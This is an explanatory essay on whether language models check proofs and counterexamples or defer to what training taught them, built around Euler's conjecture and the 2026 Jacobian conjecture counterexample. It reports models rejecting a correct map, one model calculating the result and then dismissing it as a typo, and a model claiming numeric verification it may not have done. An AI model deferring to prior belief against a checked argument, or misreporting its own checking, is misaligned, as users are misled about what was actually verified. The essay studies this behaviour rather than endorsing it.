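# Whether language models check proofs or defer to what they already believe

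## What it means to check a claim whose status is known

Developers train language models to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Much of that text is about mathematics, so along with definitions and techniques, a model learns which problems mathematicians have settled and which they have not. That knowledge can interfere with checking an argument that contradicts it, such as a proof of a statement the model learned was unproved or a counterexample to one it learned was true. The model can work through the argument, or it can judge the argument by whether the conclusion fits what it already believed. Either way, the user gets a fluent verdict with reasons, and it is often impossible to tell from a single reply which of the two happened.

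### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think is true but have neither proved nor refuted. A proof derives the statement from axioms and earlier results, with each step following from what came before. A refutation can be much shorter. Many conjectures are claims about every object of some kind, and a single object for which the claim fails, called a counterexample, refutes it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give a textbook example in *Learning to Disprove*. The claim that every continuous function is differentiable is false because the absolute value function |x| is continuous but has no derivative at zero, where its graph has a corner.

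Most conjectures can be classed as open, proved or refuted, but some problems don't fit these groups neatly. Erdős Problems, mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of questions posed by Paul Erdős, also uses the label "solved" for questions resolved by something other than a proof or disproof. Many of these ask how large something can be, rather than for a yes or no. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, charts 1,221 problems from the site's database: 336 proved, 139 disproved, 101 solved in some other way and 645 unresolved. In Huschenbeth's discussion thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), Bloom says it is partly a matter of taste when a problem counts as solved, for instance when someone has proved a statement for all large integers and only a finite computation remains. A statement may also have neither a proof nor a refutation from the axioms in use, as Adamczewski (2026)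 notes in *OEIS Open* about the 492 open conjectures on integer sequences in his benchmark.

### How a model comes to hold a status

A claim's known status is whether a model's training data describes it as open, proved or refuted. The model learns this status from many sentences in papers, textbooks and forum posts that call a problem open or credit someone with solving it. Training on these sentences makes the model likely to produce similar ones.

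The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. If someone settles a problem after that date, the model still treats it as open unless a user or a search tool supplies the news. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. A model with a cutoff in April 2026 treats that conjecture as open. It also treats the Jacobian conjecture as open, which was disproved in July 2026. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states this conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map with a non-zero constant Jacobian has a polynomial inverse.

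Two models with different training cutoffs can therefore disagree about a problem's status, so the same argument can agree with what one model believes and contradict what the other believes. Adamczewski and Bloom date the statuses in their benchmark for a similar reason, describing its 68 problems as open as of August 2026. Adamczewski points out that once someone resolves a conjecture, the proof may enter the training data of later models. He suggests leaving out conjectures resolved before a model's cutoff when comparing models.

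A problem's listed status can also be wrong long before a model's training cutoff. The website Erdős Problems warns under each open problem that the label reflects the owner's current belief and that there may be literature he does not know of. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini model over the 700 problems that the site marked as open in December 2025. They obtained meaningful answers to 13, eight of which already had solutions in print. One of those eight solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had answered a question of Erdős. Feng and colleagues also describe a case in which an example published by Marshall Hall refuted a conjecture decades before Erdős posed it. A model that learned from the website that these problems were open learned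 something false. Models presumably also lag behind recent solutions, because when a problem is solved in the last few months before the cutoff, the training data still contains decades of text that call it open.

### Why a counterexample can be hard to find and easy to check

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for n greater than 2, at least n positive nth powers are needed to make a sum that is itself an nth power. For cubes he was right, because two cubes never add up to a cube. For fifth powers the conjecture implies that four of them never add up to a fifth power. It survived for nearly two centuries, until Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported the result of a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer. Their paper is two sentences long, and its content is one equation:

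$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Anyone can confirm the equation by hand. The four terms on the left are 14,348,907, 4,182,119,424, 16,105,100,000 and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is the fifth power of 144. The calculation requires no number theory, no trust in Lander and Parkin and no opinion on whether Euler was likely to be right. An explicit counterexample like this is one kind of certificate, a finite object whose correctness a routine calculation can settle.

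Finding the equation was harder than checking it. There are about 21 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 150 (repeats allowed), and only one choice gives four fifth powers that add up to another fifth power. Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, repeated the search on a laptop in about 30 seconds, so the gap between finding and checking is now modest for this equation, but it is enormous for larger solutions. Braun (2026), in *The fourth known primitive solution*, reports a solution, with one negative term, in which the number on the right is 1,956,878. His complete search tried 5.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations and used about 10.5 million hours of processor time over nine months. A computer can confirm the answer in well under a second by working out five fifth powers and adding them up.

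Checking also catches errors that look trivial on the page. Hayes became interested in the equation because he found it misprinted in a 1970 paper, with 85 in place of 84. With 85, the left side is too large by 254,933,701. He later realized that he could have caught the error without doing the sum. Three of the four numbers on the left of the misprinted equation are odd, so the left side is odd, but the fifth power of 144 is even. The misprinted equation is a near-miss, a false counterexample that differs from a correct one by a small change.

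Adamczewski and Bloom say that a problem has a "generator–verifier gap" when its solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. They say that the vast majority of open problems lack this gap because they require a proof of a general statement. The counts that Willems charts are consistent with this. Of the 645 unresolved Erdős problems, only 25 are labeled "falsifiable" (a finite counterexample would refute them) and seven are labeled "verifiable" (a finite example would prove them).

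A reader has to check a long proof in ordinary mathematical prose step by step, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. One wrong step can invalidate the proof, and the reader must also fill in what the author left out and decide whether each cited theorem applies. Experts find this slow, and their verdicts can differ. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, had thirty expert referees review 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees per proof. Referees could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, and they judged novelty and exposition as well as correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom call the resulting judgements subjective.

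The effort of checking proofs by hand is one reason researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades or verifies answers or proofs. Feng and colleagues could not have read attempts at all 700 problems, so they relied on a model-based verifier inside their agent, which passed 212 responses as potentially correct. People were able to grade 200 of these definitively and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. A judge can miss errors for many reasons, and these figures don't show that prior belief was the cause. They do suggest that judging a written proof is far from a routine calculation for a model, which leaves more room for belief to decide the verdict than when it checks a sum of fifth powers.

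### Checking and deference

A model checks a claim when its verdict depends on whether the supplied argument is correct, and defers when its verdict depends instead on prior belief or someone's say-so. A reply that contains ten lines of algebra is still deference if the verdict rests on the belief that so short a formula could not have settled a famous conjecture.

Testing what a model's verdict depends on requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. A model that checks the equation changes its verdict when only the 84 in the equation is changed to 85, while a model that defers changes its verdict when only its belief about Euler's conjecture changes.

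Imagine two judges. One learned mathematics from texts written up to 1965 and treats Euler's conjecture as open. The other learned from texts written up to the present and treats it as refuted. Each judge receives the correct equation and the misprinted one, both presented as counterexamples to the conjecture, which gives four cases.

| Equation supplied | Known status of Euler's conjecture | Type of case | Verdict by checking | Verdict by deference |
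|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 84 | Refuted | Correct argument, believed conclusion | Accept | Accept |
| With 85 | Open | Flawed argument, disbelieved conclusion | Reject | Reject |
| With 84 | Open | Correct argument, disbelieved conclusion | Accept | Reject |
| With 85 | Refuted | Flawed argument, believed conclusion | Reject | Accept |

A model could score perfectly on a test made of sound proofs of famous theorems and broken proofs of absurd claims without checking anything, because judging each conclusion by its believability would give the same verdicts as checking each argument. The two methods give different verdicts only when a correct argument supports a disbelieved conclusion or a flawed argument supports a believed one.

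A test needs both conflict cases, because a model that rejects everything will correctly reject the misprint, and a model that accepts everything will correctly accept the true equation. The flawed argument for a believed conclusion is easy to overlook because nothing about it looks controversial. Euler's conjecture is false, and a famous equation does begin with the fifth power of 27. The 1970 misprint may have reached print because everyone who read the page already knew that such an equation existed. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the general tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

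Conflict is harder to define for open problems, because the label "open" doesn't indicate whether the conjecture is true. Any complete solution contradicts the label, so a judge that relies on it will reject a claimed proof and a claimed refutation alike. Mathematicians usually also expect a particular answer, and that expectation can favor a claim that the label counts against. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two well-known twentieth-century mathematicians, each claimed a proof of the Jacobian conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors. A judge relying on the label would have rejected both proofs, correctly but without finding the errors, while a judge relying on the common expectation that the conjecture was true would have been inclined to accept them. We therefore need to know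 the judge's prior, the probability it gives to the claim before examining the argument, and not just the problem's label.

A model's verdicts can depend on both the argument and what the model already believes. Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct arguments when it believes the conclusion and 60% when it does not. If it accepts flawed arguments much less often in each case, it is checking the arguments to some degree, but its beliefs also affect its verdicts.

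### Two things that look like deference

A model that works without a calculator may drop a carry while computing the fifth power of 133, get two unequal totals and reject the correct equation. A judge that deferred to the 1965 texts would also reject it, but this model tried to check the equation and made a mistake. The mistake may be visible in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but a safer test is to give it the same sum as a bare arithmetic question, with no mention of Euler. If it drops carries just as often there, the problem is its arithmetic. If it makes mistakes mainly when the correct total would contradict something it believes, then its beliefs are affecting the calculation, and the case does count as deference. Similarly, a model may pass a bad proof of a true theorem because the error is too subtle for it to notice, not because it defers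 to its belief in the theorem. One way to find out is to plant the same error in a proof whose conclusion the model has no view about.

Declining to judge is different from deferring. If a user writes only that Euler's conjecture is false, or that somebody found a counterexample last week, without giving the numbers, the model has no argument to check. A model with the 1965 texts may answer that it knows of no counterexample and ask to see this one. It relies on prior belief because it has nothing else to use. Once the user pastes in 27, 84, 110, 133 and 144, the model can check them. If it still answers that the problem is open, so the numbers must be wrong, it has deferred.

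## How models judged the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was short enough for a social media post. Every language model in use at the time had learned from its training data that the conjecture was open, so each was in the position of the imaginary judge who had read no mathematics after 1965. People soon began pasting the counterexample into chatbots, and the replies ranged from congratulations to firm rejection.

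### What the conjecture says

A polynomial map takes one or more numbers and returns equally many, computing each new number from the old ones by addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) and so returns every point to where it started. The map that sends x to x² has no inverse, because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so the result doesn't determine the input.

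Calculus can detect this kind of folding near a single point. The partial derivatives of a map form a square table, the Jacobian matrix, and its determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around the point. If the determinant is not zero, the map is invertible close to that point. For x², the determinant is the derivative, 2x, which is zero at the fold, x = 0. For (x + y², y), it is 1 everywhere.

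A map can be invertible near every point and still send two distant points to the same place. For example, the complex exponential function has a derivative that is never zero, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. The Jacobian conjecture says that polynomial maps never do this, and that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Tao notes that requiring the determinant to be constant is no stricter than requiring it to never be zero, because a polynomial in complex variables that is never zero is constant.

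The two-dimensional version of the conjecture goes back to Ludwig Kraus in 1884, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, and Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the general question in 1939. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists results proved before 2026, including the conjecture for all maps of degree at most 2 and for two-variable maps of degree at most 100. In 2004 a Google Groups poster counted at least five published incorrect proofs and vouched for a new proof of the two-variable case after spending about a hundred hours checking it. In January 2006 a contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* reported that the new proof's author was still trying to repair a flaw in it.

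Some people searching for a counterexample expected it to be enormous. A commenter on Hacker News recalls meeting a postdoc, about ten years earlier, who was searching among polynomials in about 16 variables with 80 to 700 terms each. A model that had learned this history had good reason to doubt a short formula from a stranger.

### Three points with one image

Alpöge's map acts on three-dimensional space over the complex numbers. It sends (x, y, z) to (F₁, F₂, F₃). The first two components share an expression, called W here, and the map is shorter to write with W separated out:

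$$W = (1+xy)^2 z + y^2(4+3xy)$$

$$F_1 = (1+xy)\,W, \qquad F_2 = y + 3x\,W, \qquad F_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Zucker reproduces the post in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*. In it, Alpöge thanks one friend, Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the conjecture. He thanks another, "fable", for working during the World Cup final; this is Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model. The rest of the post is the formula for the map, the claim that its Jacobian determinant is −2, and three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). Alpöge did not explain how he and the model found the counterexample.

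The three points are easy to check because x and y appear in the formula mostly as the product xy, which is −3/2 at two of the points.

| | (0, 0, −1/4) | (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + xy | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3xy | 4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| W | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 13/8 − 9/8 = 1/2 | 13/8 − 9/8 = 1/2 |
| F₁ | 1 · (−1/4) = −1/4 | (−1/2) · (1/2) = −1/4 | (−1/2) · (1/2) = −1/4 |
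| F₂ | 0 | −3/2 + 3/2 = 0 | 3/2 − 3/2 = 0 |
| F₃ | 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

So the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise. But it is a counterexample only if its determinant is also constant. Many polynomial maps, such as x², send different points to the same place and aren't counterexamples, because their determinants vary. One Hacker News commenter said that plugging in the coordinates settles the matter in 30 seconds, but this only shows that the points share an image, which is easier to check than the determinant.

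A second argument, which doesn't use the three points, also shows that the map has no polynomial inverse. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credits his former student Stefan Maubach with noticing that F₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). A component of an invertible polynomial map cannot factor into two non-constant polynomials. Like the argument from the three points, this one still needs the constant determinant to show that the map is a counterexample.

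### Why the determinant is −2 everywhere

Multiplying out the whole determinant by hand is long and error-prone. A symmetry of the map shortens the work. Replace x by x/t, y by ty and z by t²z, for any non-zero number t. The product xy does not change, and collecting the powers of t in each component gives

$$F\left(\tfrac{x}{t},\; ty,\; t^2z\right) = \left(t^2F_1,\; tF_2,\; \tfrac{F_3}{t}\right)$$

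By the chain rule, rescaling the inputs multiplies the determinant by (1/t) · t · t² = t², and rescaling the outputs multiplies it by t² · t · (1/t) = t². These factors cancel, so the determinant at (x/t, ty, t²z) equals the determinant at (x, y, z). If x is not zero, setting t = x gives a point whose first coordinate is 1. The determinant therefore only needs to be computed at points with x = 0 or x = 1.

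When x = 0, only terms with at most one factor of x can affect the first derivatives. Dropping the others leaves

$$F_1 \approx z + 4y^2 + x(3yz + 7y^3), \qquad F_2 \approx y + x(3z + 12y^2), \qquad F_3 \approx 2x$$

The rows of the Jacobian matrix are the derivatives of F₁, F₂ and F₃ with respect to x, y and z:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3yz+7y^3 & 8y & 1 \\ 3z+12y^2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

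The bottom row has a single non-zero entry, 2. Deleting its row and column leaves a two-by-two block with determinant 8y · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. The full determinant is 2 · (−1) = −2, whatever y and z are.

The case x = 1 takes more algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give the full matrix of derivatives, in which one can set x = 1. Writing u for 1 + y turns it into

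$$\begin{pmatrix} 3(u-1)u^2z+6u^4-17u^3+15u^2-3u-1 & 3u^2z+12u^3-15u^2+2u+1 & u^3 \\ (9u^2-6u)z+18u^3-42u^2+30u-6 & 6uz+27u^2-30u+4 & 3u^2 \\ 8-6u-3z & -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding a multiple of one column to another does not change a determinant. Add 8 − 6u − 3z times the third column to the first, and subtract three times the third column from the second. With P standing for 6uz + 18u² − 30u + 4 and Q for uP/2 + 1, the matrix becomes

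$$\begin{pmatrix} -(Q+u) & Q & u^3 \\ -(P+2) & P & 3u^2 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's determinant is −1 times that of its upper left block, which is −(Q + u)P + Q(P + 2) = 2Q − uP. Since 2Q = uP + 2, all the terms in y and z cancel, so the block's determinant is 2 and the full determinant is −2.

The cancellation looks miraculous from the formula alone. Tao points out that the determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have degree as high as 18, so all 1,329 possible non-constant coefficients have to vanish. He also gives a geometric explanation, in which the three colliding points correspond to the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear factor and a quadratic one. He published that explanation two days after the post, so a model given the formula on the first evening had only the algebra to work from.

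Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged does not alter the determinant or separate the merged points, so the conjecture also fails in every dimension above three. It remains open in dimension two. Ramos and colleagues checked the determinant, the three points and the extension to higher dimensions in Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had already checked the result in Lean, another such program, by the morning after the announcement. Anyone who rejected the map as a counterexample was therefore wrong, which makes it a good item for testing models.

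### Woolf's test of fourteen models

Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2026) ran what appears to be the largest comparison of models on this counterexample so far. He sent the same message to 14 models from 14 developers, with default settings and no web search. He took the wording from a chat with Claude Fable 5 that a Hacker News user had shared. In that chat, the model searched the web and learned that it had found the counterexample itself, so leaving search on would have spoiled the test.

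Woolf's first message asked for help, said that the writer might have found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and gave the formula, the determinant and the three points. In the second, Woolf presented the same mathematics as a strange equation produced by a cat jumping on the keyboard, and did not name the conjecture. Woolf's post reports one verdict per model on the first message and quotes some of the replies to the second.

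| Reply to the discovery message | Models | Quoted replies to the cat message |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the counterexample | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1, Qwen3.7 Max, Seed 2.0 Lite | Seed accepts outright; GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark and DeepSeek recommend or await further checks |
| Rejected it, saying the determinant is not constant | GLM 5.2, Laguna XS 2.1, Mercury 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, North Mini Code | Nemotron rejects again; Mercury calls the expression consistent; GLM's reasoning arrives at −2 |
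| Hit the length limit without an answer | MiniMax M3 | Accepts the stated facts but never mentions the conjecture |
| Asked for more information | Claude Opus 4.8 | None |

The seven acceptances show that a model can identify a problem as open and still accept a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote in the same reply that the problem had been open since 1939 and that Woolf's map would resolve it. The acceptances are weaker evidence that the models checked anything. Woolf's message already contained the number −2 and the shared image, so a model could repeat both without computing them. Gemini wrote that it had verified every claim numerically and symbolically, but a model can write that without checking anything. A tendency to agree with users could also explain the acceptances. Woolf never sent a false map, such as his own with one coefficient changed, so a model that accepts everything would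 have matched the best performers.

Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to classify because it neither checked the map nor rejected it. It already had the whole certificate, but according to Woolf, it would not confirm or deny the counterexample without more information, though it believed that the counterexample already existed.

The cat message was meant to provoke more disbelief. Woolf summarizes the results as similar, but the responses he quotes suggest that some models responded differently. Mercury 2, which had rejected the map when the user claimed a discovery, now described a "complete check" and called the expression "perfectly consistent". GLM 5.2 had also rejected the map, but its reasoning now considered whether the determinant "really is -2 everywhere" and whether this was a known counterexample. Nemotron still rejected it, agreeing that the map sends different points to the same point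 but joking that the cat had lied about the determinant. It also called the map cubic, although the formula contains terms of degree seven.

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recognized the conjecture without being given its name. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it "remains a major open problem" and recommended independent verification and a search for transcription errors. DeepSeek said that the map had the claimed properties at the points it had checked, but that everything depended on whether the determinant was constant. This was correct, since a determinant can equal −2 at several points and vary elsewhere. MiniMax M3 accepted that the map is locally invertible everywhere, then explained the three points by saying that separate sheets of the map come together. Gao explains that this cannot happen because distinct preimages never merge in a locally invertible map. The number of preimages can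 fall only when some of them escape to infinity.

### Bad algebra or disbelief

All five models that rejected the discovery message gave the same reason, that the determinant varies from point to point. The determinant is constant, so each model made an algebraic error. Woolf says he lacks the mathematics to find the errors. The models could have tried to check the map and failed, or they could have decided that it must be wrong and then produced algebra to match. A model could also have made a genuine mistake and not looked for it because it already disbelieved the result.

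Ordinary mistakes could easily account for all five. Suppose a model differentiates F₁ with respect to x and forgets one term from the product rule, 3y³(1 + xy). At the point (1, 1, 0) the correct matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 13 & 41 & 8 \\ 30 & 52 & 12 \\ -4 & -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is −2. The forgotten term turns the 13 into a 7, and the determinant becomes 94. On the plane x = 0 the same mistake changes nothing, so the model would find −2 there and 94 here, and conclude that the determinant is not constant. Most slips have this effect, because a constant determinant requires every other coefficient to cancel. Five models making five unrelated mistakes would probably all end up rejecting the map, so their agreement is not a sign that they shared a prejudice.

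Woolf's reading of the reasoning traces supports the same conclusion. He reports that even there, the models were not skeptical that a random person had found the counterexample. I'd expect a model that rejected the map because of its source to mention the source at least sometimes. But Woolf's remark only covers doubts about the person, and a model could trust the user's sincerity while still assuming that the conjecture is true. The traces may also omit things that influenced the verdict.

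The cat message provides weak evidence in the other direction. Mercury 2 and GLM 5.2 seem to have changed their verdicts after Woolf removed the conjecture's name and the claim of a discovery, as we would expect if the name had been pushing them toward rejection. Chance could also explain the change. If each of the five models gets the determinant right in 40% of attempts, whatever the wording, about two of them should succeed on a second attempt. Woolf's post does not say how many times he ran each message. The two messages also differ in more than the name, since one comes from a hopeful discoverer and the other from somebody joking about a cat.

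Disbelief could also affect whether a model rechecks its work. A model that computes a determinant of −2 has a result that conflicts with what it learned, so it may go back over the calculation. A model that makes a slip and gets a varying determinant has the result it expected, so it may stop there and keep the mistake, even though it did real algebra. A model without this bias could have caught the mistake with little work, by picking one point where its formula gives something other than −2 and computing the nine derivatives there as plain numbers.

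Algebra mistakes seem the better explanation of the five rejections, because this explanation needs no extra assumption and fits the reason all five gave, but belief may also have contributed. Woolf's post links to the full replies, and finding the first wrong line in each would help separate the two explanations. A mistake in an early derivative, before the model has a total that could conflict with its belief, would suggest ordinary error, while a correct calculation of −2 that the model then abandons would suggest deference.

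### What individual users saw

A Hacker News user reported something close to that last pattern. The user gave the map to GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and said that the model computed everything itself and still did not believe it. In the quoted reply, the model acknowledges that the two facts would make the map a counterexample, but argues that the formula probably contains a typographical error because the conjecture is still open.

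This is the clearest case of deference among the reports. The argument fails because the formula on the page has a constant determinant and sends three points to the same point, so it is a counterexample even if a typo made it differ from the intended formula. It would have been reasonable to doubt the calculation, but that would have called for redoing it. Qwen3.7 Max made a milder version of the same mistake in Woolf's test, where it accepted the counterexample on the condition that the map was not the result of a typo.

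GPT-5.6 Sol also accepted the map outright in Woolf's discovery test, so it gave opposite verdicts on the same mathematics. The difference may be due to the effort setting, the wording, or chance.

Other users on Hacker News saw models check far more than they needed to. One watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, verify the map in seven different ways. Another gave ChatGPT the map with no context except a request to describe the function. ChatGPT worked out what the function implied, checked the arithmetic four times, and then wrote its own symbolic checker in case someone had tampered with SymPy, the algebra package it was using. In these chats, the models' prior beliefs seem to have made them check more without deciding their verdict. How much a fourth or seventh check adds depends on whether it could go wrong independently of the others.

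Smaller models gave less stable results. One user reported that Qwen 3.6 27B verified the map but attributed it to someone named Shestakov in 2004. Another user reported that a compressed copy of the same model went back and forth before claiming that the determinant was not constant. The same user got wrong answers from a compressed copy of GLM 5.2 on several attempts, at two reasoning settings. These failures make it a little less likely that GLM's apparent success with the cat message was luck, although the copies and prompts may have differed. A third user reported that VibeThinker 3B found the counterexample valid, repeatedly argued against this because the problem was unsolved, and eventually answered only "-2."

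These anecdotes can show that a behavior occurs, but not how often. Most lack a full transcript, the users chose different settings and tools, and people are more likely to post a chat in which a model appears to panic than one in which it gets the determinant right.

*One Tiny Map* (Aragon, 2026) describes a model that doubted the counterexample and then accepted it after checking. When Aragon told it about the counterexample, it answered that the conjecture was famously open, that claimed proofs of famous problems almost never survive, and that it knew of no such result. It then entered the map into a computer algebra system, found a determinant of exactly −2, confirmed the three points and withdrew its objection. Aragon does not say whether his first message included the formula. If it did, the model deferred to its prior belief before checking. Otherwise, it had nothing to check until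 the formula arrived, and its initial doubt was reasonable. The essay also promotes Aragon's own verification tool and presents the story as a lesson about checking, so he may have tidied the details.

He also reports that the model's first answer was that the map appeared to reach every point of the target space, a mistake corrected when exact calculation revealed a curve that the map misses. Random sampling had almost no chance of hitting that curve. Any model that accepts a claim about all points after testing a few could in principle make the same kind of mistake, although sampling is much more likely to detect a varying determinant than a single missing curve.

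In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, John D. Cook describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that the premise was wrong, that no counterexample existed and that the problem remained open. It also asked for a source and offered to look into it. It did answer the question, saying that mathematicians were divided on whether the conjecture was true. Cook had given it no formula, so this was not a refusal to check one. Claude's information was outdated, and it stated that information too confidently, because its training data could show at most that nobody had published a counterexample before the cutoff.

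*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes a different response to news of the refutation given without an argument. The prompt gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro the news and asked if the related Gaussian Moments Conjecture might now have a small counterexample too. The model produced one in four variables with no further human help. After seeing that example, Claude Fable 5 found another in three variables and supplied independent algebraic checks.

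## How much weight a problem's known status deserves

GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong to dismiss Alpöge's formula as a probable typographical error. But most people who claim to have settled a famous problem are mistaken, and a judge who rejected all their claims without reading them would rarely be wrong. The case for deferring to a problem's known status depends on that record and on the fact that anyone who checks an argument can make a mistake.

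### Famous problems attract wrong proofs

*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) describes two failures that were recent at the time. Deolalikar claimed to have settled P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, but readers found fundamental flaws. In June 2011 Gerhard Opfer announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. His proof already looked unsound when the article came out.

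Experts can't read every such paper. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution is worth reading. He wrote the list in 2008, after people asked his opinion of a preprint that claimed a fast method for telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Without reading it, he replied that it didn't seem plausible enough to be worth the time. Three commenters said the paper looked good, but the author later retracted the claim because of a bug.

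Some of the ten signs concern presentation, such as a long explanation of standard material. Others concern the mathematics, as when the argument proves something far too strong, contradicts a known impossibility result, or uses techniques that seem "too wimpy" for the problem. Aaronson calls this last sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one.

Alpöge's post would have done badly on Aaronson's list. It built on no earlier work, offered a formula with no new idea to explain it, and needed only calculus and algebra to confirm. Aaronson warns that a paper can fail these tests and still be right. His signs help readers decide which papers to spend time on, which makes sense for a hundred-page proof. They save almost no time when the whole argument is a formula and three points, because checking it takes about as long as deciding whether to check it.

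### Checkers make mistakes

Even a judge who reads the argument has reason to be cautious. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a chapter of his 1739 *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observes that no mathematician, however expert, fully trusts a new proof on first finding it. His confidence grows each time he rereads it, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. The rules of mathematics may be infallible, but people make mistakes in applying them, so Hume treats "I found no error" as weaker evidence the more often that person has been wrong before.

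Hume also argued that every estimate of our own reliability needs a further estimate of its reliability, and so on until no belief is left. Philosophers have mostly rejected this argument. Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, says it fails and notes that it disappears from Hume's later work. The observation about mathematicians doesn't depend on this argument. A checker can allow for mistakes once, by using a realistic error rate, without an infinite regress.

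### What one check is worth

Bayes' rule shows how to combine an error rate with a prior. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

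Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million claimed solutions to famous problems is correct, and that a check passes 99% of correct claims and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100 million claims, 100 are correct and 99 of those pass. Of the 99,999,900 wrong claims, 999,999 pass. A claim that passes therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, even though the check is right 99% of the time.

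Each further pass multiplies the odds by 99, provided that the checks are independent.

| Independent passes | Odds, correct to wrong | Probability that the claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 99 to 999,999 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 999,999 | About 1% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 999,999 | About 49% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 999,999 | About 99% |

Given these numbers, a model reasons well if it reads a long proof once, finds nothing wrong and answers that the proof is probably still flawed. Its verdict also depends on the argument, since finding no error made the claim about a hundred times more likely. But the model shouldn't report an error it didn't find.

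### Why asking again helps less

The table is based on the assumption that a wrong proof that passes one check is no more likely than any other wrong proof to pass the next. That is unrealistic when the same model does every check, because a model that accepts a false lemma or misunderstands a definition the first time will probably do so again.

Suppose instead that half of the wrong proofs that pass in the example do so because of a blind spot, so that 0.5% of all wrong proofs pass this model's check every time. The odds can then rise by a factor of at most 1/0.005, or 200, no matter how many times the proof passes. A claim that started with a one in a million chance of being true would have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance after a thousand passes.

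Using a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, and they have also learned the same known status for a problem, so several of them can reject a correct counterexample for the same bad reason. This is consistent with Hume's order, in which a friend's approval adds more than another rereading, because the friend is less likely to repeat the writer's mistake.

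A check is even less reliable when someone keeps generating proofs until one passes. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the routine of Liam Price, an amateur who has helped to solve several Erdős problems. He asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until something looks workable. Price then relies on mathematicians to check the result. He needs them because even if a check passes only 1% of wrong proofs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 wrong attempts will pass.

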